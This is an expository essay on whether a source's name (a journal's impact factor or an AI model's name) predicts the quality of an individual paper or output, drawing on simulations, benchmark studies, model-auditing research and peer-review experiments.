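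Waltman and Traag simulated a field of 2,000 articles and 20 journals that publish 100 articles each. Most of the simulated articles have low or moderate value and a few have very high value. Authors send every article to the most prestigious journal first. Its referees estimate the value of each submission, with some error, and the journal accepts the 100 with the highest estimates. The other 1,900 go to the next journal, and so on until the last journal accepts the remaining 100.

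Each article then receives a citation count equal to its value multiplied by a random factor for luck. Waltman and Traag set the overall spread of citations to match measurements from real fields and varied how much of that spread came from luck. They counted how many of the 200 most valuable articles an evaluator would find by picking the 200 with the most citations, or the 200 in the journals with the highest impact factors. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and averaged the results.

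When the referees made no errors, the impact factor was the better guide however accurate the citations were. When the referees were very inaccurate, citations were always better. Between these extremes, the impact factor was better if referees were at least moderately accurate and citations at least moderately inaccurate. The two top journals hold exactly 200 articles, so an evaluator who picks those articles is in effect relying on the referees' judgment. That makes sense when the referees' judgment was more accurate than the later citations are.

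The impact factor was slightly more useful with more journals, because they sort the articles more finely. But each journal also has to be large enough for luck to average out. With a single journal the impact factor would be useless, and with one article per journal it would equal the citation count.

The combined indicators did best. When referees were moderately accurate, a score weighted 75% to citations and 25% to the impact factor beat citations alone, except when citations were almost perfect. A score with the weights reversed always beat the impact factor alone. Combining the indicators helps because their errors are separate. Later researchers may overlook an excellent article that is in a good journal, and referees may reject one that goes on to collect many citations.

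In real life, the referees' errors and the errors in citation counts overlap. A famous journal probably brings its articles extra citations, so an article that the referees overrated may also be highly cited. Waltman and Traag acknowledge that their model leaves this out. They also had no data on how accurate referees are, so they tried several values. The simulation therefore can't show which indicator is better in practice, but it does refute the claim that the impact factor must be worse.

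### Leydesdorff's reply

Leydesdorff (2017) answered an early version of the argument on a mailing list for bibliometricians. He pointed out, with some irony, that the case for the impact factor assumes that the articles in a journal are fairly similar in value. He conceded that the ecological fallacy does not imply that an individual's value is independent of the group's, only that the group may fail as a predictor. But he objected that "one loses control of the prediction", since it works in some cases and not in others.

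That is true of any imperfect evidence, including citations and referees' reports. But Leydesdorff is right that an average alone doesn't show how often it will mislead. An evaluator also needs to know how much the items from that source vary and how large the errors are in a check of the item. With both figures, the evaluator can calculate how far to rely on the average and how far on the check.

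### How much weight to give the source

Suppose a check gives an item a score, and the evaluator also knows the average quality of items from the same source. The best estimate of the item's quality is a weighted average of the two:

$$\text{best estimate} = w \times \text{item evidence} + (1-w) \times \text{source average}$$

$$w = \frac{\text{within-source variance}}{\text{within-source variance} + \text{variance of the check's error}}$$

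The *item evidence* is the check's score, on the same scale as the source average and corrected for overall harshness or leniency. The *within-source variance* is the average squared distance between an item's true quality and the source's average. The *variance of the check's error* is the average squared distance between the score and the item's true quality. The weight $w$ is close to 1 when the source's items vary widely in quality and the check is precise, and close to 0 when they vary little and the check is noisy.

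A little algebra shows where the weight comes from. Let $V$ be the within-source variance and $E$ the variance of the check's error. If the check's errors are unrelated to the item's quality, the average squared error of the combined estimate is

$$w^2E + (1-w)^2V$$

This average squared error is smallest when $w = V/(V+E)$, where it equals $VE/(V+E)$. Using only the check gives an average squared error of $E$, and using only the source gives $V$. Combining them gives a lower error than either alone, unless the source or the check is perfect. Mixtures did well in the simulation for the same reason.

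Educational testing has long used the same rule. *Correcting for Bias* (Brennan and Lee, 2022) describes a 1947 version by the statistician Truman Kelley, which estimates an examinee's true score by moving the observed score towards the average of all examinees. The weight on the observed score is the test's reliability, so the score moves further when the test is less reliable.

The rule can reverse the ranking of two items. Suppose one item scores 80 and comes from a source that averages 60, while another scores 75 and comes from a source that averages 70. Within each source, quality has a standard deviation of 10 points.

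| Standard deviation of the check's error | Weight on the check | Estimate for the item that scored 80 | Estimate for the item that scored 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.8 | 76 | 74 |
| 10 points | 0.5 | 70 | 72.5 |
| 20 points | 0.2 | 64 | 71 |

The item with the higher score is the better bet when the check is precise, but once the check is noisy enough, the lower-scoring item from the better source is. If the two sources had the same average, the item that scored 80 would stay ahead in every row. So a source's average can get a large weight and still not help anyone choose, when all the available sources are about equally good.

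Price's *The NIPS Experiment* used the disagreements at NeurIPS in 2014 to estimate that the noise in one reviewer's score had a standard deviation between one and four times that of the papers' true quality. If we treat all the submissions as one source, a single review should get a weight between 0.06 and 0.5, with the rest going to the source's average. The average of three independent reviews has a third of the error variance, so it should get between 0.16 and 0.75. A later analysis by Cortes and Lawrence favours the upper ends of these ranges, because it found that shared judgment and personal opinion contributed about equally to the variation in scores. Even at the upper end, someone who has read a paper once should probably move their opinion halfway back towards the average of all the submissions.

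### Two models and one reviewer

Many AI outputs are either right or wrong, which makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose one model gets 80% of its answers right and another gets 60% right. A reviewer who doesn't know which model wrote an answer passes 75% of right answers and rejects 75% of wrong ones. The reviewer passes an answer from the weaker model and rejects one from the stronger. Which answer should the user prefer?

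Out of 1,000 answers from the weaker model, 600 are right and 400 are wrong. The reviewer passes 450 of the right ones and 100 of the wrong ones, so an answer that passes has an 82% chance of being right. Out of 1,000 answers from the stronger model, the reviewer rejects 200 of the 800 right ones and 150 of the 200 wrong ones, so a rejected answer has a 57% chance of being right. An answer from the weaker model that passes is therefore a better choice than one from the stronger model that is rejected.

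With a reviewer who is only 60% accurate, the order reverses.

| Answer | Chance it is right, reviewer 75% accurate | Chance it is right, reviewer 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model, passed | 92% | 86% |
| Weaker model, passed | 82% | 69% |
| Stronger model, rejected | 57% | 73% |
| Weaker model, rejected | 33% | 50% |

Odds are convenient for finding the point where the order changes. Before the review, the odds that an answer is right are 80 to 20, or 4, for the stronger model and 60 to 40, or 1.5, for the weaker one. If the reviewer's accuracy is $a$, a pass multiplies the odds by $a/(1-a)$ and a rejection divides them by the same number. The two answers are equally good when

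$$1.5 \times \frac{a}{1-a} = 4 \div \frac{a}{1-a}$$

This gives $a \approx 0.62$. A user with a reviewer more accurate than 62% should go by the review, and otherwise by the model.

The accuracy a reviewer needs for the review to count for more than the model's name depends on how far apart the models are. If the models are right 80% and 75% of the time, the reviewer needs to be right only about 54% of the time. If they are right 95% and 60% of the time, the reviewer needs to be right about 78% of the time. A user choosing between two similar models can therefore mostly ignore which one gave an answer, provided that a reasonably competent person checks it.

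The table also shows that the stronger model's answer still has a 57% chance of being right even after the better reviewer rejects it. A rejection makes an answer more likely wrong than right only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model, which here means above 80%. Whether a 57% chance is good enough to act on depends on how bad a mistake would be.

The calculation assumes the reviewer is equally good at judging both models' answers, which may not hold if the stronger model's mistakes are subtler. It also assumes the reviewer doesn't know the model's name. Otherwise, the user may count the model's reputation twice.

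### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its origin?

A related mistake, which philosophers call the **genetic fallacy**, is to accept or reject a claim because of where it came from rather than what supports it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains the usual reasoning, that a belief's origin doesn't make it true or false, with the example of a cat on a mat. If the cat is on the mat, the belief that it is there is true whether a priest or a convict holds it.

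But a belief's origin can still be evidence of whether it is true. If a person with good eyesight looked at the mat in daylight from a few feet away, their belief that the cat is there is very probably true. Klement considers it sound to argue that a belief is probably true because the process that produced it yields true beliefs much more often than false ones. Reasoning from a model's track record has the same form, as long as the answer is of the same kind as those in the record.

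It is harder to argue that a claim is false by pointing to its bad source. A magic eight-ball is unreliable, but it still answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time. To conclude that a claim is probably false, we need a source that is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare. They may be rare for yes-or-no questions, but on tasks with many possible answers, such as writing a program, a poor source can easily be wrong nearly every time.

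Paulus and colleagues make a similar point about journals, arguing that publication in a low-impact journal is no sign of low quality, only the absence of a sign of high quality. This can't be strictly true, because if a famous journal's name raises the chance that a paper is good, the lack of that name must lower it. But the effect can be tiny. Suppose that 300 of a field's 1,000 papers are good, and that a famous journal publishes 20 of the 1,000, 16 of them good. A paper in that journal has an 80% chance of being good. A paper published elsewhere has a 29% chance, compared with 30% for the field as a whole.

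The lack of a sign of quality is stronger evidence when nearly everything good would have that sign. Paulus and colleagues give the example of a book missing from a library's catalogue, which probably isn't in the library. The committees that discount every economics paper outside the top five journals act as if those journals published all good economics.

### Track records as evidence about experts

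People face the same choice when experts disagree. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two experts to believe. The novice can look at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and biases, and track records, and at how many other experts agree with each. Only the arguments concern the disputed claim itself, and they are often the hardest to use, because the novice can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* likewise describes trying to settle the issue for oneself as extremely unpromising.

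Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that novices can check a track record even when they couldn't have answered the questions themselves, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy at another. Ordinary people in 2000 could not work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see it. Similarly, people who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after the repair. If somebody repeatedly gets such things right, and there were many ways to get them wrong, luck is a poor explanation.

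This works well for some AI outputs. A user who can't read code can still see whether a web page the model wrote loads, and can build up its track record from many such pages. It works less well for an unexploited security flaw, or for a scientific claim that nobody has tried to replicate. Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the trial to investigate the expert witnesses.

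Goldman also explains that a second opinion adds evidence only if its holder is more likely to agree with the first opinion when it is right than when it is wrong. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone.

Suppose that two reviewers in the two-model example, each 60% accurate, judge independently. If both pass the weaker model's answer and reject the stronger model's, the weaker model's answer is more likely to be right, at 77% against 64%. But if the second reviewer copies the first, the chances stay at 69% and 73%, and the stronger model's answer is still the better choice.

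### When inspection is complete

A source's name is useful as evidence about qualities we haven't seen. If a check revealed everything relevant about an item, the name would add nothing, so the weighting rule gives a check without error a weight of 1 and the source average a weight of 0. But someone who knows everything about a source can still learn a lot by looking at the item, because items from the same source differ.

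A formal proof comes closest to the ideal, because once a reliable program has checked every step, the proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem people wanted to prove.

Most inspections are far from complete. A referee sees the paper, but not the experiments the authors left out or how carefully they recorded their data. A reader who follows an argument closely may still not know of counterevidence that a specialist would have considered. In such cases, the source is still evidence about what the inspection missed.

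Software tests are an example of a strong but incomplete check. Suppose a set of tests passes every correct program and catches 90% of the faulty ones. Of 1,000 programs from the model that is right 80% of the time, 820 pass, and 20 of those are faulty. Of 1,000 from the model that is right 60% of the time, 640 pass, and 40 of those are faulty. The error rate is 20% before testing and 2.4% among programs that pass for the stronger model, and it falls from 40% to 6.3% for the weaker one. A program that passes is still about two and a half times as likely to be faulty if it came from the weaker model. If the tests caught 99% of faulty programs, both rates would fall below 1%, but the weaker model's would still be more than twice as high.

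## How well a model's name predicts the quality of one output

A journal's name on a paper shows that an editor judged that particular paper worth publishing, however unreliable the judgment. A model's name goes on everything the model generates, including work that any editor would have rejected, so in this respect it is more like the name of the laboratory that wrote the paper.

### Selecting work and producing it

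A selective journal's name gives readers some protection against weak papers, but a model's name gives them none against weak outputs unless somebody screens them first.

In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted security flaws in real software and asked 11 AI agents to find and repair them, in 250 tasks. The instructions did not reveal the type, location or number of the flaws. A repair passed only if it blocked the attacks and left the software working. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 67% of its attempts. With four attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 79% of the tasks. Someone who could always pick out a working repair from the four attempts would therefore raise the success rate from 67% to 79% without a better model.

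Some AI systems do part of this selection themselves. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the model, describes it as testing its own work as it goes. If an agent discards attempts that fail its tests, the user receives output that has passed a check, but usually can't tell how strict the check was.

It is also easier to measure how good a model is than how good a journal is. Getting a journal to judge the same paper repeatedly is hard, and NeurIPS had to set up a second committee to judge papers even twice. But a user can give a model the same task thirty times, or a hundred old tasks with known answers, and count the successes. This track record can be very precise, but it applies to the next output only if the task is similar and the model hasn't changed.

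### Two models, one project

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 21.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often as either of the other two, but any one project it delivers is still more likely to fall short of the professional standard than to meet it.

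How often would a client have done better with the lower-ranked model? Anthropic gives only the averages, so the answer depends on how far the models succeed on the same projects. Let $p_S$ be the stronger model's success rate, $p_W$ the weaker one's, and $c$ the amount by which joint successes exceed what chance would produce. Then

$$P(\text{only the weaker succeeds}) = p_W(1-p_S) - c$$

If the outcomes are independent, $c$ is zero, and GPT-6 Astra succeeds where Fable 5.2 fails on $0.208 \times 0.587$, or about 12%, of projects. But some projects are hard for every model, which makes $c$ positive. Results on CWE-bench give a rough idea of how large $c$ is. Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks there that GPT-6 Astra never solved in four attempts, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Opus 5.5 never did. If the outcomes had been independent, these numbers would have been about 54 and 38, so the correlation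 between the two models' results was about 0.46. The middle column below applies that correlation to the freelance projects, although the tasks and models differ.

| Outcome on one project | Independent | Correlated as in CWE-bench | As correlated as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Fable 5.2 succeeds | 32.7% | 23.5% | 20.5% |
| Only GPT-6 Astra succeeds | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0% |
| Both succeed or both fail | 55.1% | 73.5% | 79.5% |

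The first row exceeds the second by 20.5 points in every column because the models' averages differ by that amount. Correlation makes the stronger model a safer choice, since the weaker one would rarely have done better, but it also makes the choice matter less often.

In an equal mixture of projects by Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, the correlation between the model's name and success would be 0.22, which is within the range of 0.11 to 0.43 that Thelwall and colleagues found for journals and expert grades. The comparison is loose, because success is all or nothing while the expert grades have several levels. These two models' success rates are also far apart. The four best agents on CWE-bench were within three percentage points of each other on single attempts, so knowing which of them wrote a repair would tell a reader almost nothing about whether it works.

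### One model, different tasks

A model's performance can vary more between kinds of task than two models' performance differs on the same kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users.

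If half the tasks were of each kind, the kind of task would correlate with success at 0.54, well above the 0.22 for the two models. The press picked out these categories because they differ so much, so a typical pair would give a lower figure. "OpenAI's agents" may also cover several models. But someone who trusts the agents with serving code after watching them monitor training runs for a month is relying on their record at the wrong kind of task.

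Success rates also vary with the length of the task. In October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. In March the figures were 23% and 13%, so a track record from March was badly out of date by October.

Even the order of two models can change between tasks that look alike. Anthropic lists two tests of agentic coding, and Opus 5.5 beats GPT-6 Astra on one (45.5% to 42.8%) but loses on the other (62.3% to 65.5%). Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues grouped security flaws into ten classes and found that Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each led in three, Gemini 4 Argon in two and Meta's Muse Wonder in one, with a tie in the last. The agent ranked first overall was therefore not the best in every class.

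### Model, task and luck

Statisticians can split the variation in scores into parts. A simplified version of the formula in *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) is

$$\text{score} = \text{overall average} + \text{model} + \text{item} + \text{model} \times \text{item} + \text{luck}$$

The *model* term is how much better or worse the model does than others across all items. The *item* term is how easy or hard the item is for all models. The *model × item* term covers a model's strengths and weaknesses on specific items, such as doing unusually well on one kind of security flaw. *Luck* is what changes when the same model tries the same item again. The full formula also has terms for the LLM judge that gives the score. A model's overall average is evidence only about the *model* term. If each model tries each item only once, nobody can tell a model's weakness on an item from bad luck.

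*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 models 30 times each on six sets of tasks, including science problems, programming and writing sonnets. The largest sources of variation were the difficulty of the items and the tendency of particular models to do well or badly on particular task sets and items. Differences between whole runs accounted for only 0.6% of the variation.

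That 0.6% makes the models look more consistent than they are. It measures only differences between whole runs, and good and bad luck on single items mostly cancels out over a run. Potatmitis and colleagues could not explain another 26.7% of the variation, much of which is presumably the same model getting the same item right on one run and wrong on the next. This happened on CWE-bench, where Opus 5.5 succeeded on some runs and failed on others for 66 of the 250 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so for 44.

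Users can't easily remove this random variation. A common suggestion is to set the model's "temperature" to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word. When Potatmitis and colleagues tried this with a small OpenAI model, the results still varied about as much between runs.

A much larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), broke down the variation in scores on six benchmarks for more than 4,000 openly available models that people had submitted to a public leaderboard. The benchmark accounted for 43% of the variation, because some benchmarks are harder than others. The contributor who submitted the model accounted for about 9%, and the model's architecture, or basic design, for 4%. All the components that belong to the model and not to the benchmark add up to roughly 27%. The model's share of the variation in single answers must be smaller, because each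 benchmark score averages hundreds or thousands of questions, which removes most of the luck.

Hardy and colleagues also estimated each model's general ability, corrected for noise, and compared the resulting ranking with the published one. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. Only one model in the top 1% of the leaderboard stayed there after the correction, but about 90% of those in the top 10% stayed in the top 10%. A place near the top is therefore good evidence that a model is good but poor evidence that it is the best, as with the strictest selection at NeurIPS.

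### Predicting a single result

Predicting whether the next output will work is different from splitting up past variation. Researchers usually measure such predictions with the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. In the mixture of freelance projects by Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, the model's name alone would score 0.62.

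In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) tested ways to predict whether an agent would solve a given task, using four coding benchmarks. The simplest method used only the agent's average success rate on other tasks from the same benchmark. A second method added another language model's ratings of the task, such as how much specialist knowledge it required. A third ignored the agent and used only how often other agents had solved the task.

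| What the prediction uses | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus the task description | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus the code, tests and a correct solution | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Only other agents' success on the task | 0.85 | – | – | 0.84 |

On the two benchmarks with figures in the last row, predictions from the task alone were better than predictions from the agent alone. The rows come from slightly different tests, but those differences probably don't explain a gap of more than 0.1.

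The second row matters most to somebody about to hand over a task, who has a description but no solution yet. The description helped on three benchmarks but not at all on GSO, where agents have to make programs run faster. Perhaps nobody can tell how hard a program will be to speed up without looking at it.

Track records are also much less useful when the tasks change. When Ge and colleagues predicted results on one benchmark from each model's average success on the three others, the AUC fell to 0.57 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.64 for GSO. All four benchmarks involve coding agents, so coding scores are probably even less useful for choosing a model for legal work.

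Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, 497 agents and 5,230 tasks. Predicting results from the agent alone gave an AUC of 0.715. Adding the average difficulty of the benchmark raised it to 0.806, and adding the difficulty of each task raised it to 0.937. The last figure is inflated because the task difficulties were estimated from the same results they were used to predict. When Krsteski and Meyer tried to estimate difficulty before any agent had attempted the tasks, their best method reached a rank correlation of only 0.40 with the true order, and 0.23 on a benchmark that was new to it.

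The agents' names probably predicted quality better in these studies than they would for most users. The larger study's agents run on models released between 2023 and 2026, and it is easy to predict that a recent model will beat one that is three years old. Someone choosing among this month's best models will find much smaller differences between them. A sensible source average for the weighting rule is therefore the model's record on similar tasks rather than its overall score.

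### When models make the same mistakes

If one model's name is weak evidence, a user might ask several models and trust the answer they agree on. This works well only if the models make different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

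When two models are both wrong, they can be expected to give the same answer more often than random picking would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who fall for a trick question also tend to give the same wrong answer. But the reason for the overlap makes little difference to a user who relies on agreement. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agree on has a 98% chance of being right. Now suppose both are wrong on 10% of questions, rather than the 4% expected from independent mistakes, and choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. An answer they agree on then has a 92% chance of being right, which is still good evidence, but the risk of error is about four times as high.

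*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often chose a different one. Here a user would have done better to rely on the best model's name than on the consensus.

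Differences between models are easier to exploit when a program can check the result. The three leading agents on CWE-bench together repaired 226 of the 250 repositories, compared with 198 for the best one alone. The user doesn't need to know which agent to trust, because running the tests shows which repair works.

Shared errors also weaken checks by an LLM judge. Kim and colleagues had one model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models. The effect was often strongest for models from the judge's own company, even though the judge compared only the answers.

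### One name, several systems

All of these measurements depend on the name referring to the same thing each time, and often it doesn't. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, lower than both of the rivals that Fable 5.2 later beat. Somebody who knows only that "Claude Fable" did a piece of work can't tell which version's record applies.

Even the version number does not always identify the model that wrote an answer. Anthropic automatically sends many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. In most of its applications, Opus 4.8 answers questions to Fable 5.2 that trigger the cybersecurity safeguards, and Opus 5 answers those that trigger the biology safeguards. Anthropic discloses this, but in its table of results, the cybersecurity and protein-design scores in the column for Fable 5.2 belong to a different model, Claude Mythos 5.2. A reader who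 uses that column to decide how far to trust an answer about a security flaw may be relying on Mythos 5.2's score when Opus 4.8 wrote the answer.

The software around a model, called a scaffold or harness, also affects the result. It supplies the instructions, the tools and often a way to search for information. Ge and colleagues predicted results well by giving each model and each scaffold its own ability score and adding the two. A company that changes the scaffold therefore changes the source of the output, even if the model stays the same.

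Developers sometimes replace a model but keep its name. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling whether a number is prime fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version responded less well to the instruction to reason step by step. The model had therefore not necessarily become less able, but anyone who judged its June answers by its March record would have overestimated their accuracy.

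Two model names can also refer to the same system. Kim and colleagues found that Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. If they share a model, a user who consults both doesn't get an independent second opinion.

### Checking which model a provider serves

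Many companies run openly available models for paying customers. They can save money by using a compressed version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, or by quietly serving a smaller model. The customer sees only text and can rarely tell from one answer which model or version produced it.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) describe a way to test whether a provider is serving the model it names. An auditor sends the same prompts many times to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of answers. If answers within a set are clearly more similar to each other than to answers in the other set, the auditor concludes that the provider is serving something else. With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration to the model 77% of the time. The researchers applied it to 31 commercial services that offered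 Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had released.

A difference means that Meta's published test results may not describe what the customer is buying. It doesn't prove fraud, or even that the answers are worse, since the provider may have added a watermark or adjusted the model for some other reason. The method also needs a trusted copy for comparison, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as Claude or GPT.

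A provider that wants to cheat can make detection much harder. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based only on text have trouble detecting a mildly compressed model, or a substitute model that answers a random fraction of requests. If one request in ten goes to the substitute, the difference between the two sets of answers shrinks to a tenth, and the auditor needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect it. A provider could also recognise the auditor's prompts and send those to the real model. An auditor can learn more from the probabilities a model assigns to each word than from the text alone, but many providers don't release them. Cai and colleagues also consider secure hardware that can certify which model is running, but this requires the provider's cooperation.

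Academic publishing has a similar fraud, in which criminals copy the title and registration number of a real journal, set up a convincing website and charge authors to publish there without any review. The website Retraction Watch keeps a list of these hijacked journals. Readers can usually expose one by looking for the paper on the real publisher's site. Users can't look up an AI output this way, so anyone who doubts the model's name has to trust the provider, run a statistical audit or judge the output without relying on the name.

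## How the name of the source changes the judgement

The name on a piece of work can distort how people judge it, even when the name is correct. To measure this label effect, researchers show the same work to separate groups of judges under different names. If the groups are large enough, a consistent difference between their judgements must come from the name.

### Famous and obscure authors

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 1982, the psychologists Peters and Ceci took twelve articles from twelve respected psychology journals, replaced the authors' names and universities with invented ones, and sent each article back to the journal that had published it. Only three of the 38 editors and referees recognised an article, so the other nine articles went through review. The journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

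The experiment doesn't prove that the journals had originally accepted the articles because of their authors' prestige, since it had no comparison group of articles resubmitted under their original names. *Publishing Without Journals* (Lorig, 2026) cites it alongside the NeurIPS experiments as evidence that peer review is unreliable. If the psychology journals were as inconsistent as NeurIPS, where a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, they would have had only a 2% chance of rejecting at least eight of the nine articles. If their decisions were pure luck, with the 80% rejection rate they had at the time, the chance would have been 44%. Without knowing how inconsistent their reviewing was, we can't say how much the invented names mattered.

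Later experiments did have comparison groups. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers for a conference on web search and data mining into two groups. One group saw the authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other did not (double-blind review). Nearly all of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group.

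Reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to papers from prestigious sources than the double-blind scores predicted. The odds that they recommended acceptance were 2.10 times as high for papers with an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook, 1.63 times as high for those with a famous author, and 1.58 times as high for those from a top university. If a paper would otherwise have a 30% chance of being recommended for acceptance, these multipliers raise it to 47%, 41% and 40% respectively. The experiment found no statistically significant effect for papers with a female author.

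The names also affected which papers reviewers asked to review. Reviewers who saw the names asked for fewer papers than those who didn't, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. Tomkins and colleagues therefore warn that the two groups may have been assigned papers for different reasons.

The multipliers may be too high for another reason. The analysis used double-blind scores to measure a paper's quality, but the scores of two double-blind reviewers had a correlation of only 0.38. Even the average of two such scores is a little under half noise and personal taste. If famous authors' papers are better than this imprecise measure indicates, the analysis would attribute some of the papers' quality to the authors' names. One check would be whether fame predicts a second double-blind reviewer's score once the first one's is known. If it does, that part of the effect can't come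 from seeing the name.

### One manuscript, two authors

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a single manuscript, written by two economists at the same university. Vernon Smith had won the Nobel prize in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations, while Sabiou Inoua was at the start of his career and had 42. A finance journal invited more than 3,000 researchers to review the paper and showed each of them Smith's name, Inoua's name or no name.

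The cleanest comparison uses 313 reviewers whose invitations did not mention an author, so the name could not have influenced whether they took part.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The odds that a reviewer recommended rejection were about 6.5 times as high with Inoua's name as with Smith's. This effect is much larger than those at the conference, but a Nobel laureate is an extreme case, and the experiment used only one paper at one journal.

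A reviewer could reasonably think better of a paper by a Nobel laureate, since an author's record is some evidence about what the manuscript doesn't show. But the reviewers also rated Smith's version higher on whether the conclusions followed from the data and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reviewers can judge a figure by looking at it, so an author's record should hardly matter there. Huber and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing spreads to everything connected with it.

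In ordinary reviewing, the invitation often names the author too. When the invitation named Smith, 39% of the researchers who replied agreed to review, compared with 31% when it named nobody and 29% when it named Inoua. Those who agreed to review a paper by the unknown Inoua were more lenient, which partly offset the disadvantage. After this self-selection, the difference between showing Inoua's name throughout and showing no name was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

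Other experiments have found smaller or less regular effects. Tomkins and colleagues describe a study by Rebecca Blank of 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review*, which found no significant difference between single-blind and double-blind decisions for authors at the top or bottom institutions, while authors at middling ones did better when referees could see who they were. In another experiment, 4,147 scientists rated abstracts that differed only in the author's country and university, and the paper's title sums up the result as *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*. A university's name may influence reviewers less than a Nobel laureate's because many reviewers know the laureate's record, while a university employs both good and bad researchers.

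### Citations before and after publication

These experiments changed the names of authors and institutions. A journal's name is usually attached to a paper only at publication, and may then affect how often other researchers cite it. Papers in famous journals get more citations, but this could be because those journals choose papers that would have been cited more anyway.

*Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2022) used preprints, versions of papers put online before a journal publishes them, to separate the two explanations. A journal can't affect a paper's citations before publishing it, so early citations show how citable the paper is by itself, and a jump after publication shows what the journal adds. Traag matched 727,186 preprints, mostly in physics and mathematics, to their published versions.

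A simple comparison of the two counts would mislead, because journals may publish the most citable preprints faster and so leave them less time to collect early citations. Traag therefore modelled how citations build up over time. The expected number of new citations at any moment is

$$\text{rate} \times f(t) \times (m + \text{citations so far})$$

The factor $f(t)$ shrinks as the paper ages, and $m$ is a constant that gets an uncited paper started. The bracket means that papers with many citations attract more. Before publication, the *rate* is $\lambda$, the paper's own citability. After publication it is $\lambda\theta$, where $\theta$ is the journal's multiplier. If we ignore the few citations from before publication, the long-run total is about

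$$m\,(e^{\lambda\theta} - 1)$$

Condensed matter physics papers from 2016 in *Nature* had an estimated multiplier between 6.0 and 9.9. If $m$ is 30 and $\lambda$ is 0.265, the formula gives a paper in *Nature* about 200 citations with a multiplier of 7.7. The same paper would get about 340 in *Science*, with a multiplier of 9.5, and about 9 as a preprint, with a multiplier of 1. Traag gives similar totals as an illustration and warns that the estimates are very uncertain. The *Nature* total is about 22 times the preprint total, although the multiplier is only 7.7 times as large, because the extra early citations attract later ones.

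Both explanations were right. Higher-impact journals published papers that were more citable to begin with (an average correlation of 0.54 between impact and citability, on logarithmic scales), and they also had higher multipliers (0.45).

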